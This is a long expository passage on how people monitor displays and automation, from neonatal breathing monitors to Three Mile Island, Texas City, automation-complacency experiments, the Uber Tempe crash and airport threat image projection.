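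Clinicians usually judge the size of a breath by watching the chest rise and checking whether the heart rate improves. A respiratory function monitor measures each breath with a sensor attached to the mask and displays its volume, called the tidal volume, and how much air is leaking.

Clinicians do look at the respiratory function monitor. Batey, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *The newborn delivery room of tomorrow*, report that clinicians spent 29% of their time looking at the monitor, compared with 1% without it, while their time looking at the baby fell from 46% to 29%. The paper cites two studies for these figures. One of them, Katz, Weinberg and colleagues (2019), *Visual attention on a respiratory function monitor during simulated neonatal resuscitation*, can't be the source of the comparison, because all 20 participants had the monitor. Those participants treated a manikin and looked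 at the tidal volume more than at any other reading.

The comparison comes from the other study, which recorded the gaze of team leaders during 14 real resuscitations at two hospitals. The monitor was present every time, but the researchers masked its screen in eight cases. Leaders had little reason to look at a masked screen, and it got 1% of their gaze. In the six cases where they could see the readings, it got 29%. That rise was statistically significant, and so was a fall from 8% to 3% in looking at other objects. The fall in looking at the baby was not significant (*p* = .05), which Batey and colleagues don't mention. With so few cases, it could be due to chance.

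If the fall from 46% to 29% is real, it isn't trivial, because it means about 31 fewer seconds looking at the baby over three minutes of ventilation.

### What the trials found

*Respiratory function monitoring during neonatal resuscitation* (Fuerch, Thio and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the three randomised trials that compared a visible monitor with a hidden one. The trials included 443 babies in total, all premature.

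| Trial | Babies | Primary outcome | Result with the monitor visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, published in 2012 | 49 | Air leaking from the mask | Less leak |
| Madrid, published in 2019 | 106 | Tidal volume when registered, need for surfactant when published | No difference in need for surfactant |
| Seven hospital units in six countries, published in 2021 | 288 | Share of breaths within 4–8 millilitres per kilogram | No significant difference |

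The Madrid researchers found less leak and fewer overly large breaths when the monitor was visible. But they changed their primary outcome after registering the trial, which makes it easier to mistake a chance result for a real one. Fuerch and colleagues rated both smaller trials as having a high risk of bias.

The third trial, *A multi-centre randomised controlled trial of respiratory function monitoring during stabilisation* (van Zanten, Kuypers and colleagues, 2021), is the strongest test of whether looking at the monitor improves ventilation. The 14 resuscitations took place in this trial, and in that small sample leaders looked at the screen far more when they could read it. Across the whole trial, however, babies whose clinicians could see the readings did not get more breaths of the right size, and mask leak did not differ significantly. Fuerch and colleagues combined this trial with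 the Melbourne one and found that clinicians reached the target volume about 30% of the time without the display and 29% with it.

The trials found no clear benefit to patients. The risk of death before leaving hospital was the same in both groups (a ratio of 1.00), but the trials were so small that the true effect could be anything from a 34% reduction to a 52% increase. Fewer babies in the visible group had brain bleeding of any grade (a ratio of 0.69), but severe bleeding was about equally common in both groups. Fuerch and colleagues had not planned to analyse bleeding of any grade. *Study protocol for the volume targeted mask ventilation versus pressure ventilation*, the plan for a newer trial, also notes that none of the earlier trials was large enough to test for brain injury. The difference in bleeding is a reason to do more research, but it is not a good reason to buy the monitor.

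A manikin experiment with almost the same title as the review, *Respiratory function monitoring during neonatal resuscitation*, suggests that clinicians can use the readings under easier conditions. When they could see the monitor, the median volume they delivered fell from 8.3 to 6.7 millilitres per kilogram, but the leak did not change. In a real delivery room, the baby moves, several people work around the bed, and the leader has other decisions to make.

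Training may be part of the explanation. Dalley, Hodgson and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing a novel respiratory function monitor for neonatal resuscitation training*, cite a survey of clinicians who had used a monitor in a large trial with premature babies. Of these clinicians, 99% said the monitor was helpful and 92% said it influenced their decisions, but 45% felt they hadn't had enough training to use it and 78% wanted more help interpreting the data. A hospital that relied on staff opinions might therefore think the monitor was working well even if ventilation had not improved.

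### Is looking less at the baby a problem?

A leader who looks at the monitor instead of the baby may be using her time well. *Addressing the Humans in the Delivery Room*, a 2025 review, warns that judging ventilation by chest movement and breath sounds can easily lead to breaths that are too small or too large. Fuerch and colleagues say that most clinicians underestimate how much air is leaking from the mask. The leader could learn more about the size of a breath from one second looking at the monitor than from several looking at the chest. The eye-tracking study recorded only the leader's gaze, so someone else on the team may also have been watching the baby.

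Ljubenovic and colleagues' results give this view some indirect support. Teams that handled the simulated emergencies better looked at the patient monitor less. Each extra percentage point in performance went with 0.23 seconds less looking, or about two seconds less for ten points. This shows that more looking isn't always better, but it doesn't show that looking less improves performance, because a team that quickly works out what is wrong can stop searching the screen, while a confused team has to keep looking.

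The efficiency argument also assumes that the monitor gives leaders better information than the baby does. If it did, one would expect them to deliver more breaths of the right size, but in the largest trial they did not. Leaders can also see things by looking at the baby that the monitor doesn't show, such as a change in skin colour or movement of the limbs. On the other hand, the trials found no clear harm, which would be surprising if leaders were regularly missing something vital. The evidence is about equally consistent with a harmless change in where people look and with a small benefit cancelled out by a small harm.

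Dwell time can't answer this question because it doesn't show how long the leader went without looking at the baby. Researchers would need to measure the longest gap between looks and, more importantly, what leaders miss during those gaps.

A simulator experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers could randomly assign teams to a visible or hidden monitor and stage some events that show only on the baby, such as a change in colour, and others that are much clearer on the monitor, such as a slow leak. If teams with a visible monitor caught more leaks and missed no more of the events on the baby, the shift in gaze would look efficient. If they missed more of the events on the baby, hospitals would have to weigh those misses against the leaks caught. Researchers would have to keep the events rare and avoid telling participants what to expect.

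The monitor's position may also affect whether clinicians use it. Dalley and colleagues tested a small monitor that sits directly above the mask, where clinicians can read it without looking far from the baby's face. Fifty clinicians tried it on manikins and rated its helpfulness at a median of about 82 out of 100. Some said it got in the way of holding the mask and blocked their view of the chest. The study did not track their gaze, and the chief clinical adviser of the company that makes the device co-wrote it.

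Simulations can't show whether babies do better. Fuerch and colleagues want future trials to measure how long clinicians spend delivering the right volume and how quickly the baby's heart rate rises above 100 beats a minute, which none of the three trials reported. Detecting a change in these measures would take far fewer babies than detecting a change in deaths. In the existing trials, about 16.5% of babies with a hidden monitor died before leaving hospital. A trial would need about 1,600 babies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 13%, which is more than seven times as many babies in total as the three trials combined.

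## Do displays show what the supervisor needs to know?

A supervisor can read the right display at the right moment and still be misled if it shows something slightly different from what she needs to know. This happened at Three Mile Island and the Texas City oil refinery, where operators acted on readings that misled them about the state of the plant.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. According to the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the system lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of its capacity, in the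 first 100 minutes.

The light for this valve showed only that the power holding it open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. They also had no gauge for the amount of water around the reactor core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. This normally works, but once the water in the reactor began to boil, steam pushed water into the pressurizer, and the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

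The operators had learned in training not to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. When they saw the level rise, they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the supply alone, even with the valve stuck open.

Some information was available but hard to see. The commission found that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Other accounts say these included the gauges for the drain tank, which collected the water escaping through the valve. An operator who walked round the panel could have seen that the tank was filling. On the front, a maintenance tag covered a light showing that a backup water valve was closed. Nobody knows why the operators also missed the light for a second closed valve. They discovered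 that both valves were closed after eight minutes, and the commission judged that this delay did not significantly affect the outcome.

The operators also faced more than 100 alarms within minutes, and the system had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell far behind and at one point jammed. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The firm that designed the control room had recognised that too many alarms could be dangerous but never solved the problem.

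| What the operators needed to know | What the control room provided | Type of failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the relief valve was closed | A light showing whether the valve had power | Content | A sensor for the valve's position |
| Whether the reactor water was boiling | Separate pressure and temperature readings | Content | A display of how far the water is from boiling |
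| Whether water was escaping into the drain tank | Gauges behind the panel | Position | Gauges on the front |
| Which alarms mattered | More than 100 alarms at once | Overload | Priorities and suppression of minor alarms |

Each remedy works for only one type of failure. A larger valve light in front of the operators would only have made them more confident that the valve was closed. Silencing the minor alarms would not have revealed that the water was boiling, because there was no alarm for that.

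Better displays might not have been enough. The operators had several other signs of a leak, including an alarm for water on the floor of the reactor building after about 11 minutes. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak often kept the pipe close to 200°F, and the shift supervisor, like the captain at Kegworth, had learned from experience to discount the reading. He thought the extra heat was left over from when the valve had opened normally.

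The commission put much of the blame on poor training and confusing procedures. It also concluded that a few fairly cheap changes to the control room could have made the accident much easier to manage. Better-trained operators might have worked out from the other signs that the valve was open, but a position sensor would have made that inference unnecessary.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a tower that separated a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts. They pumped liquid in for about three hours while almost none came out, until the tower overflowed. The US Chemical Safety Board's final report, published in 2007, found many causes, including cost-cutting, fatigue and temporary offices placed near the unit. Two of its findings concern the displays.

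The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only a five-foot stretch near the bottom. Once the liquid completely covered the sensor, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth. The liquid became less dense as it warmed, so the reading fell while the tower filled. Shortly before the explosion, the gauge showed about 8 feet when the true level was about 158 feet.

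The operator could also have worked out that the tower was filling by comparing the flow in with the flow out. But these figures were on different screens, so he would have had to remember one while looking up the other, and no screen showed how much liquid the tower held. He was running two other units as well, and he had little reason to make the comparison because the level reading looked reassuring.

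One high-level alarm went off hours before the explosion, but operators had learned to disregard it because it was a normal part of starting the tower. They routinely filled the tower beyond the gauge's range because they worried that too little liquid would damage the equipment. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The display also showed a misleading number and split a useful comparison between two screens.

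### Showing related information together

The split between the two screens violates the proximity compatibility principle, which Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell set out in 1995. Under this principle, a display should present pieces of information close together if a person has to combine them. "Close" can mean side by side, in the same colour, joined by a line or built into a single shape. The display should keep the pieces apart if the person needs each for a separate purpose, so that they don't interfere with each other.

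Three Mile Island shows why putting two readings side by side may not be enough. Water boils at a temperature that depends on its pressure. At the reactor's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch, this is about 650°F, but at 1,300 pounds it is just under 580°F. Water at 580°F is therefore about 70 degrees below boiling in the first case and at its boiling point in the second. An operator who sees "1,300" next to "580" still has to know the boiling point at that pressure or look it up. A better display would do the calculation for her:

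margin = boiling point at the current pressure − current temperature.

When the margin reaches zero, the water begins to boil. The operator can now see from one number how close the water is to boiling, but she still needs the original readings. If the margin falls, she has to find out whether the pressure has dropped or the temperature has risen, because these call for different responses. If a sensor fails, the margin will be wrong, and she can't tell why from the margin alone.

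The principle can also conflict with avoiding clutter. Putting all the information that might be related on one screen makes each item harder to find, as extra symbols do on a head-up display. Designers therefore need to know which information people actually combine, and they can't learn this from a list of the available sensors.

### Finding out what supervisors need

Goal-directed task analysis is one way to find out what a supervisor needs to know. Mica Endsley and her co-workers developed it. An analyst interviews experienced people about their goals and the decisions each goal requires, then asks what they would ideally need to know to make those decisions. The analyst sorts the answers into the three levels of situation awareness that Endsley proposed: what a person must perceive, understand and predict. The analyst asks about ideal information because people used to a bad display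 may otherwise just describe what it shows.

Developers often design displays without analysing users' requirements. In their 2021 review, Elrose and colleagues found that only one of the 15 studies of head-worn displays had done this analysis.

The method can only find needs that the experts know about. If an analyst had interviewed the Three Mile Island operators a month before the accident, they would probably have said they needed to avoid overfilling the system. The analyst might then have recommended a more prominent gauge for the pressurizer level, the reading that misled them.

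Ecological interface design tries to avoid this problem by starting from the process. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed it in the late 1980s for systems such as power stations. The analyst describes the plant at five levels, from its overall purpose, through the physical laws it must obey and the functions it performs, to the equipment and its layout. The display then makes the physical constraints visible. For example, water that enters a closed system must stay there or leave. If the display shows that more water has entered than the known stocks and outflows can account for, the operator can tell there is a leak or a faulty sensor, even if nobody predicted that fault.

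Rasmussen and Vicente also wanted displays to support three ways of working. An operator may act almost automatically, follow a familiar rule ("if this bar turns red, open that valve") or reason from her knowledge of the plant. Most displays support rules well enough, but rules don't help with a fault that nobody foresaw. She then has to reason about the plant, and a display that shows its flows of mass and energy helps her do that.

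The approach takes a lot of analysis, and the plant needs enough good sensors to measure the balances. It also doesn't show which decisions a particular supervisor makes or how often. An analyst can combine both methods, using interviews to establish who needs what and physics to find needs the interviews missed.

### Deriving a display for one goal

As a worked example, suppose the supervisor's goal at the Texas City tower is to keep the liquid at a safe level during start-up.

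To decide whether the liquid level is safe now, the supervisor needs to perceive the level and the flows in and out. To decide whether to change a flow, and which one, she needs to understand whether liquid is building up and why. To decide how soon she must act, she needs to predict when the level will reach its limit.

The physical constraint is the conservation of mass. If the liquid's density stays roughly constant,

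rate of rise = (flow in − total flow out) / cross-sectional area of the tower.

The tower was about 12.5 feet wide, so its cross-section was about 123 square feet. Liquid went in at about 20,000 barrels a day, or 4,680 cubic feet an hour. With nothing coming out, the level would rise about 38 feet an hour (4,680 / 123), or 114 feet in three hours. The liquid already in the tower and the expansion caused by heating would add to that, which is consistent with the Safety Board's estimate of 158 feet.

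The designer then has to check whether the sensors can supply the information. The level gauge works only within its five-foot range, so the display needs a second estimate, calculated from the last reliable level and the flows since then. In the first ten minutes, the calculated level would have risen by more than six feet, which the gauge, already near the top of its range, could not have shown. That disagreement is itself a warning, because it means at least one of the measurements is wrong.

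The proximity compatibility principle suggests how to lay this out. Two side-by-side bars on the same scale show the flow in and the total flow out, so the supervisor can see the difference without subtracting. Next to them, a drawing of the tower's full height marks the measured and calculated levels separately, and greys out the measured level when the gauge is at the end of its range. Below the drawing is the estimated time until the liquid reaches its limit. The product temperature goes elsewhere on the screen because she uses it for a different decision.

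The last step is to test the design against possible faults. If the outflow meter falsely read 4,000 barrels a day, the calculated level would still climb by about 30 feet an hour, so the supervisor would get a clear warning. Small errors add up over time. If the inflow meter read 2% too high, the calculated level would drift upwards by about 18 feet a day. The calculation is therefore useful during a start-up that lasts a few hours, but in normal running the system would have to reset it regularly from a reliable gauge.

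Even this display would help only if the supervisor looked at it. A person running three units might not, so the disagreement between the two levels should also trigger an alarm. Because operators at Texas City had got used to an alarm that went off at every start-up, the new alarm should stay silent during a normal start-up.

### Experiments on overview displays

Evidence that ecological displays help comes mostly from simulators. In a study reported in 2008, Catherine Burns and co-workers compared ecological, conventional and other advanced displays with licensed nuclear operators. The ecological displays improved situation awareness in scenarios that the plant's designers had not planned for, but gave no clear advantage in anticipated ones. This is what the theory predicts, though only a few crews took part.

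*Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-Based Design* (Vargas, 2015) compared three overview displays, which show the state of a whole plant at a glance. The participants were 48 control-room operators who worked at an energy and chemical company in South Africa and had an average of 13.6 years' experience. A different team designed each display, but all three teams worked from the same analysis of the plant.

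The Calm Water display shows a straight line that develops peaks and troughs when readings move away from normal. The Heat Map uses squares that turn darker red or blue as readings go too high or too low. The Visual Thesaurus uses small pictures of gauges, with a different shape for each type of measurement.

Sixteen operators used each display to monitor a simulated crude-oil unit and clicked a button whenever a reading changed between normal, abnormal and alarm. They did this while managing an unrelated process on another screen.

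| Average result | Calm Water | Heat Map | Visual Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Response time | 27 seconds | 29 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Score on the other monitoring task | 58% | 44% | 52% |
| Questions about the plant answered correctly | 33% | 40% | 42% |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 65 | 55 | 65 |

Calm Water was reliably better for detecting changes than either of the other displays. Operators using the Visual Thesaurus were reliably slower than the other two groups. On the other monitoring task, only the difference between Calm Water and the Heat Map was statistically reliable. The differences in overall awareness and workload could easily be due to chance.

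The reason Calm Water did better is less clear. When a reading changed, its button turned bold, which showed the operator where to click. The other displays had no such cue. Vargas considers whether operators just watched the buttons, but thinks this unlikely because their awareness of the plant was not significantly worse. However, the Calm Water group answered only 23% of the questions correctly in their first session, compared with 41% and 37% for the other groups, as one would expect if they were watching the buttons at first. They reached 44% in the second session, so any such habit may have faded.

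The operators also had a conventional diagram of the plant on the screen above and could respond on either display. An eye tracker was meant to record which one they used, but its data were unusable. No group worked with the conventional diagram alone, so the experiment can't show whether any of the new displays was better than it.

The low detection rates partly reflect the pace of the changes. Operators faced 24 to 47 changes in nine minutes, or 160 to 313 an hour. Vargas cites real-world rates of about three abnormal situations an hour in normal running and 53 when a plant is in trouble. He suggests that accuracy would be 60–80% at realistic rates. That is possible, but operators also have less reason to keep checking when changes are less frequent.

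### What overseers of an AI grading system asked for

People who oversee AI systems often used to do the task themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work in psychology or computer science. An AI model had marked two exercises with 41 answers each, and the participants had 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds per answer.

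Most of the people checking the AI's grading began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and many felt frustrated or useless. They then suggested checking only some of the answers, such as unusual ones, those with full marks or none, and those from students who had narrowly failed.

In a second session, each group designed its ideal interface on paper. The researchers identified four things that participants wanted:

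- **A clear role.** Some participants weren't sure whether they were supposed to grade or to oversee. One said that the layout of the answers had made her fall back into her old habits of grading. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, so that users wouldn't feel they had to judge every answer.
- **Insight into the AI's reasoning.** They asked for confidence scores, explanations and highlighting of the parts of an answer that had decided the mark. Whether such information improves oversight is a separate question.
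- **A meaningful contribution.** One participant had a better experience when he looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. Groups also wanted progress bars and the option to add encouraging comments for students.
- **Exchange with peers.** They wanted to discuss odd answers with other overseers, and one group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing the funniest. Some also wanted to talk to the AI as if it were a colleague.

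The first request bears most directly on what an oversight display should contain. An overseer whose screen lists every answer with an "accept" button may think her job is to approve them one at a time. If the screen instead groups doubtful answers and shows how the marks are distributed, she may look for patterns of error.

However, these are stated preferences. The researchers did not build the interfaces or measure whether they would help anyone find more grading errors. The 12 participants had almost no experience with AI grading and tried it only briefly, so people who do this work every week may want other things. Some requests could make oversight worse. The researchers warn that a human-like AI may help overseers feel connected to it but also bias their judgment. An overseer who checks only the answers with the lowest confidence scores will miss any errors the AI makes with high confidence.

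Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy's 1994 analysis of 57 studies found that people generally preferred the computer interfaces they performed better with, although there were many exceptions. In Vargas's study, the operators preferred Calm Water, which had the best detection rate. But they also thought the Visual Thesaurus looked easier to use than the other displays, even though they were slowest with it, and they liked the Heat Map least, although they responded about nine seconds faster with it than with the Visual Thesaurus. Clinicians' high opinion of the breathing monitor for newborn babies was also a poor guide to its results.

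A university could test the participants' ideas by planting errors in AI-graded exams and giving overseers different versions of the interface. It would need to count the errors they found and the correct marks they changed, and measure the time they took. Asking the overseers which version they preferred would still be worthwhile, because people who dislike a display may stop using it.

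## Do people keep watching automation that is usually right?

A good display still depends on someone who keeps looking at it, often through hours in which nothing goes wrong. People may miss more problems the longer they are on watch, as when a guard gets worse at watching an empty corridor over a night shift. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement, and it can happen without any automation. People may also miss problems because they have other work to do and rely on automation that usually works. This is automation complacency, and a pilot who leaves the fuel system to a computer while she deals with the radio is at risk of it even if she has just come on duty.

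The two can occur together, but they call for different remedies. A rest may restore the guard's performance, but it won't give the pilot a reason to check the fuel.

### Two hours at the clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed faint echoes from submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test as dull as their work. A single pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half hour, or on average once in 150 steps, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key.

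In Mackworth's results, published in 1948, observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Most of the decline came early, so shortening a watch from two hours to one would not have prevented it. Later researchers have found declines in vigilance in semi-automated train driving, industrial process control and the detection of computer intrusions.

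Mackworth's observers had nothing to do but watch. Most overseers have other work, and this is where complacency comes in.

### Catching what the automation misses

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the standard experiment on complacency. Forty people used a simple computer flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored a set of gauges for malfunctions. They were supposed to step in if the routine missed one.

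The routine's reliability was the share of malfunctions it caught. For some participants, it stayed at either 87.5% (14 of every 16 malfunctions) or 56.25% (9 of every 16) throughout. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

People using automation whose reliability varied caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while people using automation whose reliability stayed constant caught 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had no task besides watching the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. Detection was therefore poor only when people had both automation and other tasks, so Parasuraman and colleagues did not treat it as an ordinary vigilance decrement.

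Neville Moray later objected that missing failures doesn't prove that anyone was complacent. A person with several tasks can't look at everything, and it may be sensible to look rarely at a part that rarely needs attention. If each malfunction stays visible for ten seconds, she would have to look at the gauges 60 times in ten minutes to be sure of seeing every one. If 16 malfunctions occur in that time and the automated routine catches 87.5% of them, those 60 looks would find only the two it missed. On Moray's view, a researcher who claims complacency has to show that people look less often than the odds and consequences justify.

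This is a good objection to the word, and it also makes the problem look harder to fix, since telling people to be less complacent won't help if they are already dividing their attention sensibly. But it doesn't explain all the results. With the same 60 looks, people would have found seven of the less reliable routine's failures, yet they also did poorly with that routine when its reliability was constant. Their performance seems to have depended on whether the reliability changed, perhaps because the changes kept them unsure how much help they had.

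### Moving the automated task to the centre

In the early experiments, the automated gauges were at the edge of the display and the manual tasks were in the middle, so participants might simply have been neglecting the edge. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* by putting the automated task in the centre.

Twelve people who were not pilots did the same combination of tasks in four 30-minute sessions over two days. The routine's reliability was a constant 87.5% for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the routine off but kept the task, so the routine caught nothing.

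Even with central placement, people with constant automation were again poor at noticing its failures, while people with variable automation were not. The researchers found no sign that participants had traded one task against another, or accuracy against speed. They concluded that central placement can't prevent monitoring failures caused by automation.

The experiment shows that people can still be complacent with a central display, but not that the display's position has no effect on complacency. All twelve participants had the central display, so the comparison with a peripheral one depends on earlier experiments with other people. With six people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a moderate benefit from central placement.

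A related experiment, *The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation*, tested 11 rated pilots. When a target-finding task became automatic, its display moved nearer to a similar monitoring display, further from it or to a neutral position. The pilots did better overall with the automation. The expected benefit of the nearer position did not appear, but the sample was again too small to rule one out.

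In the SEEV model, a central position reduces the effort of looking at a display but does not raise expectancy. In the earlier water-treatment example, the oversight panel got 27% of the operator's looks when it was near her main screen. If she comes to expect no change on it, its share falls to 20% in the same position. If she also stops treating supervision as one of her current tasks, the model predicts that she won't look at the panel at all. Good placement still helps an overseer who is trying to watch, but it does little for one who has stopped expecting to find anything.

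### Does more automation make failures worse?

These experiments compared automation that failed in different patterns. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and co-workers combined 18 experiments that varied how much of the job was automated, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A hospital system, for example, could draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or carry the treatment out, with each step leaving less for the clinician to do.

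The researchers ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and correlated the ranks with people's results, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance when a person has to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse recovery from failure. Onnasch and her co-workers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the bigger trees are, the harder they fall. They found that recovery worsened most when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that included this shift, the degree of automation had a correlation of −.90 with performance after a failure.

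That number calls for caution because, judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments that crossed the line measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same research team ran both. The general trade-off has broader support, but the results vary a lot. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that more automation made performance worse, while the other four found no effect or a slight benefit. Most of the participants were students.

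Critics have mainly focused on the last point. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported finding no sign of the trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear-plant simulator. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work, where experts have many sources of information and work in crews. Wickens, Onnasch and two co-workers replied that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. The prediction therefore remains reasonably secure for a novice working alone at a screen, but much less secure for a trained crew in a control room.

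### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the operator was looking at.

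The vehicle had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. About six seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. The vehicle travelled roughly 300 feet before she looked up, about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

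Tempe police calculated that she had been looking down for 6 minutes and 47 seconds of a drive of nearly 22 minutes, so her eyes were up for about 69% of the time. The timing and length of one look down mattered, rather than her total dwell time, which might seem tolerable.

Operators also had to watch diagnostic messages on a dashboard tablet and tag events for engineers to review, which took their eyes off the road. Two-person crews had once split this work. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber switched to single-operator crews less than five months before the crash, while Cruise, a competitor, used two operators. The NTSB accepted that the tablet had made monitoring the automation simpler, but found that removing the second person had increased the demands on the remaining operator.

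The display did not make up for her inattention either. The designers relied on the operator to act in an emergency. The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake hard because Uber had ruled out emergency braking that could only make a crash less severe without preventing it. The system first alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving.

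Uber could oversee its operators using recordings from a camera inside the vehicle. But staff had to watch the recordings afterwards, and the NTSB found that they rarely did.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also blamed Uber for failing to supervise operators or to guard against complacency. The crash is an imperfect example of what Parasuraman and colleagues measured, because their participants missed failures while doing other assigned tasks and this operator was watching television. The two are related because a system that drives well for long stretches makes watching television seem safe. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact.

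### Checking where the driver looks

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its vehicles and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. A camera that tracks an operator's gaze can trigger an alarm when she looks away for too long. In Tempe, an alarm set to two seconds would have sounded about four seconds before the impact. It would also have sounded whenever an operator read the tablet for more than two seconds, so the company would have had to simplify that task or give it to someone else.

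Reminders to pay attention can keep drivers' eyes on the road, but they don't ensure that drivers respond to what they see. In a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and co-workers, 76 drivers each supervised a highly reliable assisted-driving system for about half an hour. They then encountered an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag, that the system would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, but many apparently still expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

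Monitoring drivers' attention is therefore a worthwhile guard against distraction of the kind seen in Tempe. But a company that relied on it alone could miss a driver who has perfect gaze records and still waits too long for the automation to act.

### Rotating people and handing back the task

Rotation is the obvious remedy for a vigilance decrement. In another of Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour off did not show the usual decline. Over a two-hour watch, his observers missed an average of 24% of the signals. If a fresh observer had taken over every half hour and performed as people did in their first half hour, the average would have been 16%, so rotation would have prevented only a third of the misses.

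European Union rules apply the same idea to airport security. Screeners should not normally review X-ray images for more than 20 minutes without a break of at least 10 minutes from that task, so keeping one machine in constant use takes one and a half screeners.

Rotating overseers is less promising against complacency. A new overseer is fresh, but if she knows the automation nearly always works, she has no more reason to check it than the person she replaced. She may also know less about what has happened so far.

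Handing the automated task back to the overseer from time to time gives her a better reason to look. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) compared returning the task at a time set in advance with returning it when the person's monitoring had become poor. Both improved how well people monitored the automation. Manual work also lets the overseer see malfunctions that the automation would have handled without her noticing, and it keeps up skills she will need if the automation breaks down. This approach only suits tasks that a person can safely do by hand.

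### Letting the reliability vary

The 1993 results suggest that making the automation less consistent could leave fewer malfunctions unnoticed, even if it also makes the automation less reliable on average. Of every 100 malfunctions, a routine with a constant reliability of 87.5% leaves 12.5 for the overseer. If she catches 33% of those, about 8.4 go unnoticed. A routine that alternates between 87.5% and 56.25% reliability leaves her 28.1 on average, but if she catches 82% of those, only about 5.1 go unnoticed.

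The advantage of varying the reliability disappears if the automation is already very good. Constant 99% reliability leaves one malfunction in 100, of which the overseer misses 0.67. Alternating between 99% and 90% leaves 5.5, of which she misses 0.99. With these detection rates, varying the reliability helps only if it multiplies the malfunctions left to the overseer by less than about 3.7 (0.67 / 0.18). That threshold also depends on people continuing to catch 82% of malfunctions for months, which a two-hour experiment can't show.

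Designers also cannot count on people to notice when automation becomes less reliable. If an inspection system's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, it makes only one extra error in every 20 items. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection*, a 2026 analysis of an experiment in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches, proposes a way to estimate how far reliability has to fall, within a given period of monitoring, before there is a 50% chance that a person reports a failure. An employer who knew that threshold would know how large a decline to look for by other means.

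### Planting events to find

Threat image projection, used in airport security, gives people something to find without making anything less reliable. Software adds false images of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray pictures of real bags. Screeners who report a false image learn at once that it was a test, and those who miss it are told they missed it.

It should work because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, and real bombs are far rarer than that.

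Expectancy can produce this pattern in two ways. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner, so they may never look at the target. They also demand stronger evidence before they report one. Let *p* be the probability that a target is present. If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the best policy is to report a target only when the evidence favours it by more than

(1 − *p*) / *p* to 1.

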